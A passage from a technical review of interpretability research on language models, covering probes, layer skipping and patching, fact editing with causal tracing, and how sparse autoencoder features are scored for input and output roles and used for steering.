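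High dimension doesn't cause the match with the brain, however. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello built random features of increasing dimension with no knowledge of language, and their correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04. Layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 despite having a lower dimension. When the researchers trained a WavLM layer to predict brain activity, its dimension and semantic content both rose. Dimension therefore looks like a by-product of learning useful features. Dimension and brain match don't always peak in the same layer, either. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which tested how well image captions predict responses to pictures, found the best match with the brain after the high-dimensional phase.

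### The tunnel effect in image classifiers

Image classifiers show a sharper division in some cases. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023) trained linear probes on every layer to predict an image's class. They defined the start of the "tunnel" as the layer where the probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy, and called the layers before it the "extractor". The table gives the tunnel's starting layer, with relative depth in brackets. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are sets of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

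| Network | Images | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 (0.31) | 5 (0.38) |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 (0.37) | 7 (0.37) |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 (0.42) | 8 (0.42) |
| VGG, 19 layers | CINIC-10 | 7 (0.37) | 7 (0.37) |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 (0.59) | 29 (0.85) |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 (0.85) | 30 (0.88) |
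| ResNet, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | 17 (0.50) | 17 (0.50) |

In the VGG networks, both thresholds give the same layer, so the tunnel has a clear start. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two thresholds give layers that are nine apart, so the start depends largely on which threshold is used. ResNets have residual connections, as transformers do.

The tunnel compresses the representations that the extractor builds. Representations of images in the same class move closer together, the classes move further apart, and in the MLP and VGG networks the number of directions with substantial variation falls to about the number of classes. This compression discards information that would help with other tasks. When the researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and decreased inside it.

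Resetting the tunnel layers' weights to their values before training made the network much worse, so these layers do contribute. But trained tunnels are largely interchangeable. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each task. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the later one. The later extractor scored only about 51% on that task with either tunnel. Recognition therefore depends on the extractor, while the tunnel compresses the extractor's output and passes it on. Swapping tunnels works only if the new tunnel has learned to keep enough classes apart, since one trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more.

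Deeper MLPs had longer tunnels but extractors of the same length, which complicates comparisons by relative depth. A four-layer extractor ends at a relative depth of 0.4 in a ten-layer network and 0.2 in a twenty-layer network.

A later study, *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), objects that the thresholds locate a tunnel without measuring its strength. It proposes comparing a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar images at the next-to-last layer, *a<sub>p</sub>*, with the highest accuracy at any layer, *a<sub>m</sub>*:

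$$\text{percentage retained} = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

A result of 100 means that there is no tunnel. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the network has retained 75%.

Image classifiers are a poor guide to language models in one respect, because the class is both a property of the input and the required output. Probing for it therefore can't show whether the network has recognised the image or determined its answer. Masarczyk and colleagues found that networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so their tunnels may be very short if the same holds for them, but the experiments covered only image classification.

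### Intermediate results that the model doesn't use

The main objection to this evidence is that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models for relations between concepts and their broader categories. Linear readouts worked in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they identified only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. Tiwari and colleagues compared two ways to choose which features to intervene on for truthfulness. Intervening on the features closest to a probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases, compared with 17.6% for features chosen partly by how active they were.

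Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the steps of a possible solution are known in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to write a number *N* in base *B* and report the digit at position *D*, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the steps are 16<sup>1</sup> = 16, then 255/16 ≈ 15.94, then 15, and finally the answer, 15. The main models had ten layers. Three of them, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

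Linear probes found every step of this calculation. The table numbers the layers from 0 to 9 and compares the probes with a linear regression given only *N*, *B* and *D*.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe's *R*² | *R*² from *N*, *B* and *D* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B<sup>D</sup>* | At *D*, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| *N*/*B<sup>D</sup>* | At *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| *N*/*B<sup>D</sup>* rounded down | At *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
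| The answer | At the second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Although the order of the layers matches the order of the steps, a further control gave the first reason to doubt that the model calculates the quotient at *D* and sends it to the output positions to form the answer. Some of the intermediate quantities were almost as readable in untrained networks. At *D*, training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect *R*² for *B<sup>D</sup>*, but at most 33% for the quotients.

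Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from reading *D* through attention. Accuracy was still 99.75% when they blocked layers 4 to 9, but it fell to 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked and to 35% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The model therefore relied mainly on what the output positions read from *D* very early, before the quotients were most readable there.

The decisive experiment used activation patching to test what this connection carries. The researchers replaced only what the output positions read from *D* with the corresponding values from a second prompt, the donor. Suppose that the original prompt has *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, and the donor has *N* = 100 with the same *B* and *D*. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so its answer is 6. If the output positions were using the quotient from *D*, the replacement should change the answer from 15 to 6. With replacements at every layer,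 the results were:

| The donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The connection therefore passed the output positions information about which digit to report, but no information about *N* or *B* that affected the answer. The quotients were readable at *D*, but the model didn't use them from there.

The quotient might still have reached the output by another path, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. A set with 28% of the possible connections between positions kept accuracy at 93.4%. In this set, *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output positions mostly separately and came together only there. The search found 18 connections across the three models, and 17 of them appeared in all three.

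A model uses the same weights at every position, which may explain why probes can read unused quantities so easily. Layers that learn to combine numbers at the output positions also run at *D*, where they may produce similar quantities that the model never uses. The experiments don't show how the output positions compute the answer, and Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that some form of the calculation happens there.

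## Skipping, swapping and patching layers

Lenses and probes can only suggest where a boundary lies, as Darade and Thorat's unused quotients show. To test a supposed boundary, an experimenter makes the same change at one layer after another and checks whether its effects differ before and after the boundary.

### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues applied this test to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers:

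1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream *h<sub>l</sub>* at every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again but skip layer *s*, so that the vector entering the layer passes on unchanged. A bar marks values from this run: $\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$.
3. For each later layer *l*, compare what it adds to the residual stream in the two runs.

The relative change in a later layer's contribution is

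$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

Suppose layer 50 normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when the experimenter skips layer 10. The difference, (0, 3), has length 3, so the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of zero would mean that layer 50 does not depend on layer 10.

Csordás and colleagues used ten random prompts from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to disturbed layers. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, since a late layer might depend on an earlier one only occasionally. A low maximum is more convincing than a low average would be, although some uses of a layer might not show up in ten problems of one kind.

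Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on those additions, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but work mostly independently of each other.

A variant of the experiment separates a position's own prediction from what it supplies to later positions. Csordás and colleagues picked a position at random, skipped a layer there and at all earlier positions, and measured the effect only at later positions. These still ran every layer, so the change could reach them only through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers near the very top.

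| Skipped layer | Effect on what later layers add | Effect on predictions, including the current one | Effect on later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Large | Large | Large |
| In the second half | Small | Large | Very small, except for a few layers near the top |

This test comes closest to defining the input and output sides by function, because it separates the two terms in Monea and colleagues' formula. A layer is on the input side if later positions use what it produces, and on the output side if it matters only for the prediction at its own position. The test needs no labels or unembedding, and its result doesn't depend on whether the vector resembles a word.

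Some decline in a layer's effect on later positions is inevitable with depth. Attention reads the vectors that enter its own layer, so nothing the last layer adds can reach a later position, and what the next-to-last layer adds can do so only through the last layer's attention. But this would explain a gradual decline, or a drop near the end, better than a drop in the middle. The few layers near the top that still supply information to later positions, long after most layers have stopped doing so, are an exception to a two-part division.

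The same contrast appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also had little effect on later positions, but the early layers, unlike those in the other models, seemed not to build on each other's results from earlier positions. Information started to move between positions at about layer 40 of 64, and one layer moved most of it.

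### Three other changes near the middle

In Llama 3.1 70B, three simpler measures changed at about the same depth. One was the length of the vector a layer adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the stream itself. This ratio held steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The ratio should fall somewhat too, because the stream grows as layers add to it, but that growth alone would make the decline gradual.

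Another measure was the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the stream it adds to. A negative value means the layer partly cancels what is already in the stream, a positive value means it strengthens what is there, and a value near zero means it writes in a new direction. The similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative until the middle, where it turned positive. So the early layers did much of the erasing, and the late ones mainly strengthened what was already there. However, a layer that cancels an old feature while writing a new one would show only the cancellation.

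The logit lens's predictions also began to converge on the model's final prediction at this depth. These measures are not fully independent of the skipping test, since skipping a layer that adds less removes less. But how much a layer adds can't be the whole explanation, because skipping a late layer still changed the current prediction.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models and summarised each curve by a single layer. When they skipped layers, they found the same loss of influence in the second half, but the other measures no longer coincided. The table gives relative depths on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned versions.

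| Model | Cosine similarity turns positive | KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap with the final prediction passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 28 layers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B, 28 layers | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B, 48 layers | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B, 64 layers | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Part of the gap comes from the thresholds. Csordás and colleagues looked for the depth where the lens starts to converge, but a threshold of half the maximum finds a point well into the change. The logit lens also often detects predictions late. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the divergence threshold gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on two other datasets.

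The change did not happen deeper for harder problems in either study. Hu and colleagues compared everyday reasoning questions, GSM8K and problems from a high-school maths contest, and the depths stayed about the same. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that affect later positions, weighted by the size of their effect. It did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. However, small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, so a fixed depth probably results from how large language models are trained rather than from a limit of the design.

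### Changing what earlier positions contain

An experimenter can also change the vectors at earlier positions and check whether the answer changes. In one of several such experiments in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) froze every earlier position at layer *k*, so that all higher layers read the vectors from layer *k*. This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers at those positions, whereas Csordás and colleagues skipped only one. In another experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length. In a third, they replaced the vectors for one country with those for another.

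Three 32-layer models were asked for the capitals of 194 countries. Freezing the earlier positions from about layer 15 onward, a relative depth of 0.47, did little harm, which fits the mid-network change in Llama 3.1. Since freezing removed all the later layers at those positions, the result also shows that those layers weren't compensating for one another.

When the question was about Italy, replacing "Italy" with "France" in an early layer changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In the top third of the network, the replacement did not change the answer. Comparing this with the freezing result suggests that, for a few layers after the middle, the position producing the answer still reads the country from the earlier position but no longer depends on further processing there. An investigator could place the end of the input side either near the middle, where that processing is no longer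 needed, or a few layers later, where the reading stops.

The depths also varied with the task:

- In Llemma, a model tuned for maths, freezing was harmless from layer 16 on simple sums, but random vectors were harmless only in the top tenth of the network. Skipping the attention blocks from any layer upwards reduced accuracy to chance.
- On questions about a paragraph, where the answer is a phrase from the text, Llama 2 tolerated freezing from about layer 18 to 20.
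- On the same questions, Mistral-7B reached its normal accuracy only when the change came after layer 30 of 32, although about 15 layers had been enough for capitals.

The result for Mistral-7B is strong evidence against a single boundary that holds for every task, even within one model.

### Deleting and swapping layers everywhere

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's predictions depend on any one layer and on the order of the layers. They deleted a layer at every position or swapped two neighbouring layers, then compared the output with the original model's. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on text from a large general collection. A later revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 to the wider analysis.

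Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without any retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of the layers' operations can run in either order. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, left every model very uncertain about the next token. In an earlier test, Belrose and colleagues also found that deleting any layer but the first barely increased prediction error.

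Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, attention patterns and the logit lens to propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and the model depends heavily on the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | A probe for word senses does best here, while the logit lens is still uncertain |
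| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Uncertainty under the logit lens starts to fall around the middle |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust the final probabilities | MLP outputs grow, and uncertainty generally falls further |

In the first stage, for example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the beginning of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last token. The word-sense probe in the second stage predicts whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common in the third stage, and neurons that suppress tokens become common in the fourth.

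The turn from recognising the input to determining the output would fall near the middle of the network, between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. But the deletion and swapping experiments can't locate it, because models tolerate deleted and swapped layers well on both sides. The evidence for it comes mainly from the probe and the logit lens, which have the weaknesses already described.

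Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may occur in the same layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, calls the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole scheme as a hypothesis rather than a framework.

Repeating layers gave some support for a separate final stage. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer in the block twice in a row. Repeating layers in the second half made the predictions more confident, and repeating those at a relative depth of 0.8 to 0.9 also improved scores on standard tests. The blog experiment on Qwen2-72B, where duplicating late layers broke the model, seems to conflict with this result, but it repeated the layers differently. The blogger sent the output of a whole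 block back to the block's first layer, while Lad and colleagues sent each layer's output back only to that layer. A model may keep working when the output of a late layer goes back a short way, but not when it goes back several layers.

### The same test on protein models

Protein language models treat amino acids as tokens, so testing them can show whether the pattern depends on human language. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skipping test on 26 models from seven families. Two of the families generate proteins from left to right. The other five fill in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides, so they have no "later positions" in the usual sense. For these models, the researchers hid 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at a random selection of positions, and measured the effect at the remaining hidden positions.

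In most families, skipping an early layer again affected other positions much more than skipping a late one. In the widely used ESM2 family, the contrast was visible at 35 million parameters, clear from 150 million, and strongest at 15 billion. ESM2 reads in both directions, so the loss of influence in late layers doesn't depend on left-to-right prediction. The models that read in both directions also had a second group of layers with little effect near the start of the network, so they don't divide simply into two parts.

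The pattern was weakest in ESM3, which accepts a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence. Skipping layers in the first half had comparatively little effect on other positions, and the late low-effect region was less distinct. The vectors for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for its structure through the first 60% of the layers, then diverged from them. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form, which leaves most of the other processing to later layers. When they used each layer's predictions to estimate the effects of mutations, ESM3's estimates also hardly improved until after the 60% point. But DPLM2 accepts both kinds of input too and showed the usual pattern, so a second kind of input can't be the only cause. DPLM2 started from a model trained only on sequences and may have kept that model's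 organisation.

In ProGen3, the contrast did not grow with model size as it did in most other families. ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and this may spread useful work more evenly over the layers.

### How an intervention can mislead

Skipping a layer can exaggerate its importance. Suppose layer 10 adds 5 to one coordinate whatever the input, and layer 11 always subtracts 5. The number carries no information, but if an experimenter skips layer 10, layer 12 receives −5 instead of the usual 0. Its output may then be badly wrong even though the model has lost no information it needed. Replacing layer 10's contribution with its average would avoid this problem. Lad and colleagues think something similar happens when they delete the first layer, because the rest of the network receives vectors unlike any in training, as well as lacking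 information about the current token.

Other layers can also compensate for a skipped one, which makes it look unimportant. Suppose that layer 20 adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, and layer 25 then adds whatever is needed to bring the score to 3:

| | Layer 20 adds | Layer 25 adds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 20 skipped | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The output is the same in both runs, so an experimenter who measures only the output would conclude that layer 20 does nothing. The formula that Csordás and colleagues used would show the dependence, because layer 25's contribution changes from 1 to 3, a relative change of 2. Lad and colleagues cite this kind of self-repair as one possible reason models tolerate the loss of a middle layer.

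These problems may account for part of the contrast between the two halves, because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the network and has more opportunities to grow. Replacing the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" reduces this risk, because the model could have produced the new vector itself, unlike a random vector or one missing a layer's contribution. The country swap is therefore the cleanest of these tests, but it still differs from a normal run because other positions may have received information about "Italy" in the layers before the swap.

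### Finding a fact and editing it

If an intervention shows which layer carries a fact, that layer would seem to be the best place to change the fact. Researchers often look for it with causal tracing, the form of activation patching in the Space Needle example. The tracing effect is the share of the correct answer's lost probability that returns when they restore part of the clean run:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}{p_{\mathrm{clean}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}$$

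In one run, adding noise to "Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this effect predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly and replaced each with a false one using ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the pattern for the subject retrieves a different answer. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which its developers chose based on average tracing results.

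At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably mattered mainly because the last one failed. It failed largely because of the architecture, since what the last MLP adds at the subject can't reach the position that produces the answer. But the result also held for editing methods that left more variation. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage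 points. Tracing helped most, by only about 3 points, when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a sentence with a noised subject, a task that closely matches the tracing experiment.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact in a normal run, while an edit only has to override that fact somewhere. This also explains how edits can succeed in late layers where replacing a country had no effect. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz inserted vectors that the models produce naturally, whereas ROME searches for any vector that yields the new answer. So a successful late edit is not evidence that the input side extends that far.

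Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened this point. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and applied it to a case where editing had seemed to confirm that particular components controlled a behaviour. The best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. Changing a behaviour by editing a chosen location is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

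Tracing can also place a single fact in different layers depending on the wording of the sentence. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20.

Some later studies found tracing more useful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies editing in models that process images as well as text. On a detailed test of whether edits generalise, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, the last three layers scored 70.9, and layers chosen separately for each input scored 76.3. However, the traced layers did worst on the matching test of whether unrelated knowledge stayed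 intact.

The audio study doesn't necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, because it used tracing effects averaged over many facts. Averages can identify a region that is suitable on the whole, even if the result for one fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. Park and Jo (2026) found this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens in several steps. On average, tracing and editing both identified the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, but the best layers for editing overlapped only partly with those found by tracing, so they chose the layers to edit by trying edits at different depths.

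## Sorting features by what triggers them and what they cause

A single layer can hold thousands of features, some of which may identify the input while others determine the output. Sorting individual features can therefore reveal a division that measurements of whole layers would blur. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has two vectors. Its column of *W*<sub>enc</sub> determines which inputs activate it, and its row of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction in which the residual stream moves when an experimenter strengthens the feature. The two vectors don't have to mean the same thing. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, treats the encoder as a set of probes without known labels and represents each feature only by its decoder row.

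### The input score and the output score

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature a separate score for each of the two roles. They first apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder row, treating it as a residual stream vector, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Both scores use this list, ℓ.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each sentence where it is most active. If *T* is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

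$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without amplifying the feature. Amplifying means adding ten times the activation of the strongest feature. In each run they find the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank *r* among the *V* tokens of the vocabulary, and probability *p*, then

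$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{amplified}} - P_{\mathrm{normal}}$$

The rank makes almost no difference to the output score. A token at rank *r* can't have a probability above 1/*r*, so any token with a probability of at least 1% is in the top 100. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is above 0.999 for such a token. The output score is therefore almost equal to the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

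Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 features. Two of their examples show the contrast:

| | Feature in layer 8 | Feature in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens under the logit lens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| "She saw a", with medium or optimal amplification | Continues with a teacher | Continues with a girl whose hair is a mess |
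| "She saw a", with high amplification | Mostly repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

The layer-8 feature affects the output without promoting its own word. When it is strong, the model continues as if it had just read "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. The feature records what the model has read, and later layers turn that record into a prediction. The layer-22 feature makes the model more likely to write "hair". None of the tokens that activate it most are on its list, which would make sense if it is usually active just before the word appears.

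### Where the two kinds of feature occur

In both Gemma models, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. From a relative depth of about 0.66 onwards, the pattern reversed. Between these depths, features typically scored low on both.

In Gemma-2-2B, a depth of 0.66 is about layer 17, where Lys and colleagues also placed the shift from input to output. Both results depend on the unembedding, which makes their agreement less impressive. The scores also describe the typical feature in a layer, and some features still record the input well past the middle of the network. For example, one feature in layer 16 has an input score of 0.8 for forms of "exposure" and an output score of 0.

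Few features score high on both measures. Most of those that Arad and colleagues examined behave more like the "primary" feature than the "hair" feature. For example, a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it makes the model write "lenses", which appears further down. A feature for "mission" in layer 20 similarly produces "statement". Across the sample, features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur next to their top token. A feature that records the input can therefore have a high output score if its list includes a word that commonly follows its top token.

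### Choosing features to steer a model

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. Researchers usually choose features for this by looking at the texts that activate them. If many features only record the input, this method will often select ones that don't steer well.

Arad and colleagues tested this by counting how often steered text contained tokens from the feature's list. Without selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, while random selections of the same size gave no significant improvement. Selection still clearly helped when they tested only late layers, where output scores are generally higher. However, the test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

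AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. These are the results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
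| All features, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All features, as first reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features by output score, based on a comparison with the results first reported for AxBench. Compared with their own results for all features, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selecting by output score therefore helps, but part of the reported improvement comes from differences between the two sets of measurements. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

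#### Selecting by a change in confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, select features without using a list of tokens. They amplify a feature and measure how much the probability of the model's top prediction changes:

$$\Delta C = -\ln\Big(\max_v p_{\mathrm{amplified}}(v)\Big) + \ln\Big(\max_v p_{\mathrm{normal}}(v)\Big)$$

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ*C* is −ln 4, or about −1.39. A positive value means the model has become less confident. The method favours features with large changes in either direction, whatever tokens they promote.

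They tested it on 90 sparse autoencoders, trained on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Average steering scores were higher than with the output score in all three models:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Relative to the output score's own results, the increases in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. These figures may also be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues ranked features by the size of the change, tried several groups, and kept the group that steered best for each autoencoder.

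The same study tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are better for steering. To measure interpretability, it had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was only 0.298 before selection and 0.08 after it, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weak correlation is less surprising given that the interpretability score tests only what activates a feature, while steering depends on what the feature causes. The study also compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within one autoencoder are better for steering than the rest.

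#### Features that respond to one thing and promote another

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated agent that describes a feature's triggers and effects separately. It finds the effects by amplifying the feature in texts that already activate it and recording which tokens gain or lose probability. For 215 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, both descriptions passed the study's tests. They meant the same thing in only 29.3% of cases:

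| Relation | Share | What activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Language models did much of the judging, so the exact shares are uncertain. A second model agreed with the first on 87.1% of decisions about whether a description of effects passed, and on 80.4% of decisions about whether the study had explained the link between triggers and effects. Using both descriptions to choose features for steering worked better than using the output score, and the area under the curve of steering score against the share of features kept was 30.5% larger.

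Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observing when a feature is active can't establish what it causes. Suppose one model outputs *x* and another outputs *x* + 5*y*, where *y* is zero on every ordinary prompt. The two models give the same output on all these prompts, so no statistic calculated from those outputs can distinguish the models. But if an experimenter raises *y* to 1, only the second model's output changes, by 5.

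The model's gradients supply the missing information. If *F*(*h*) is the log-probability of the answer, and the experimenter plans to change the activations *h* by Δ(*h*), the expected effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big]$$

The gradient ∇*F* gives the effect of a tiny change in each direction, and calculating it takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with a linear probe's across four combinations of model and autoencoder. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe may do worse than guessing because it reads only the last position. If a feature is active only at earlier positions, the probe predicts no change, which is wrong whenever the output changes.

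One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients from the output to find influential features.

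### Neurons that promote or suppress words

Single neurons can also be sorted by their effects, and this requires no autoencoder. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream with the unembedding direction of every token. If *s<sub>v</sub>* is the vector's cosine similarity to the direction of token *v*, and the similarities have mean *s̄* and standard deviation σ, their skew is

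$$\mathrm{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left(\frac{s_v-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

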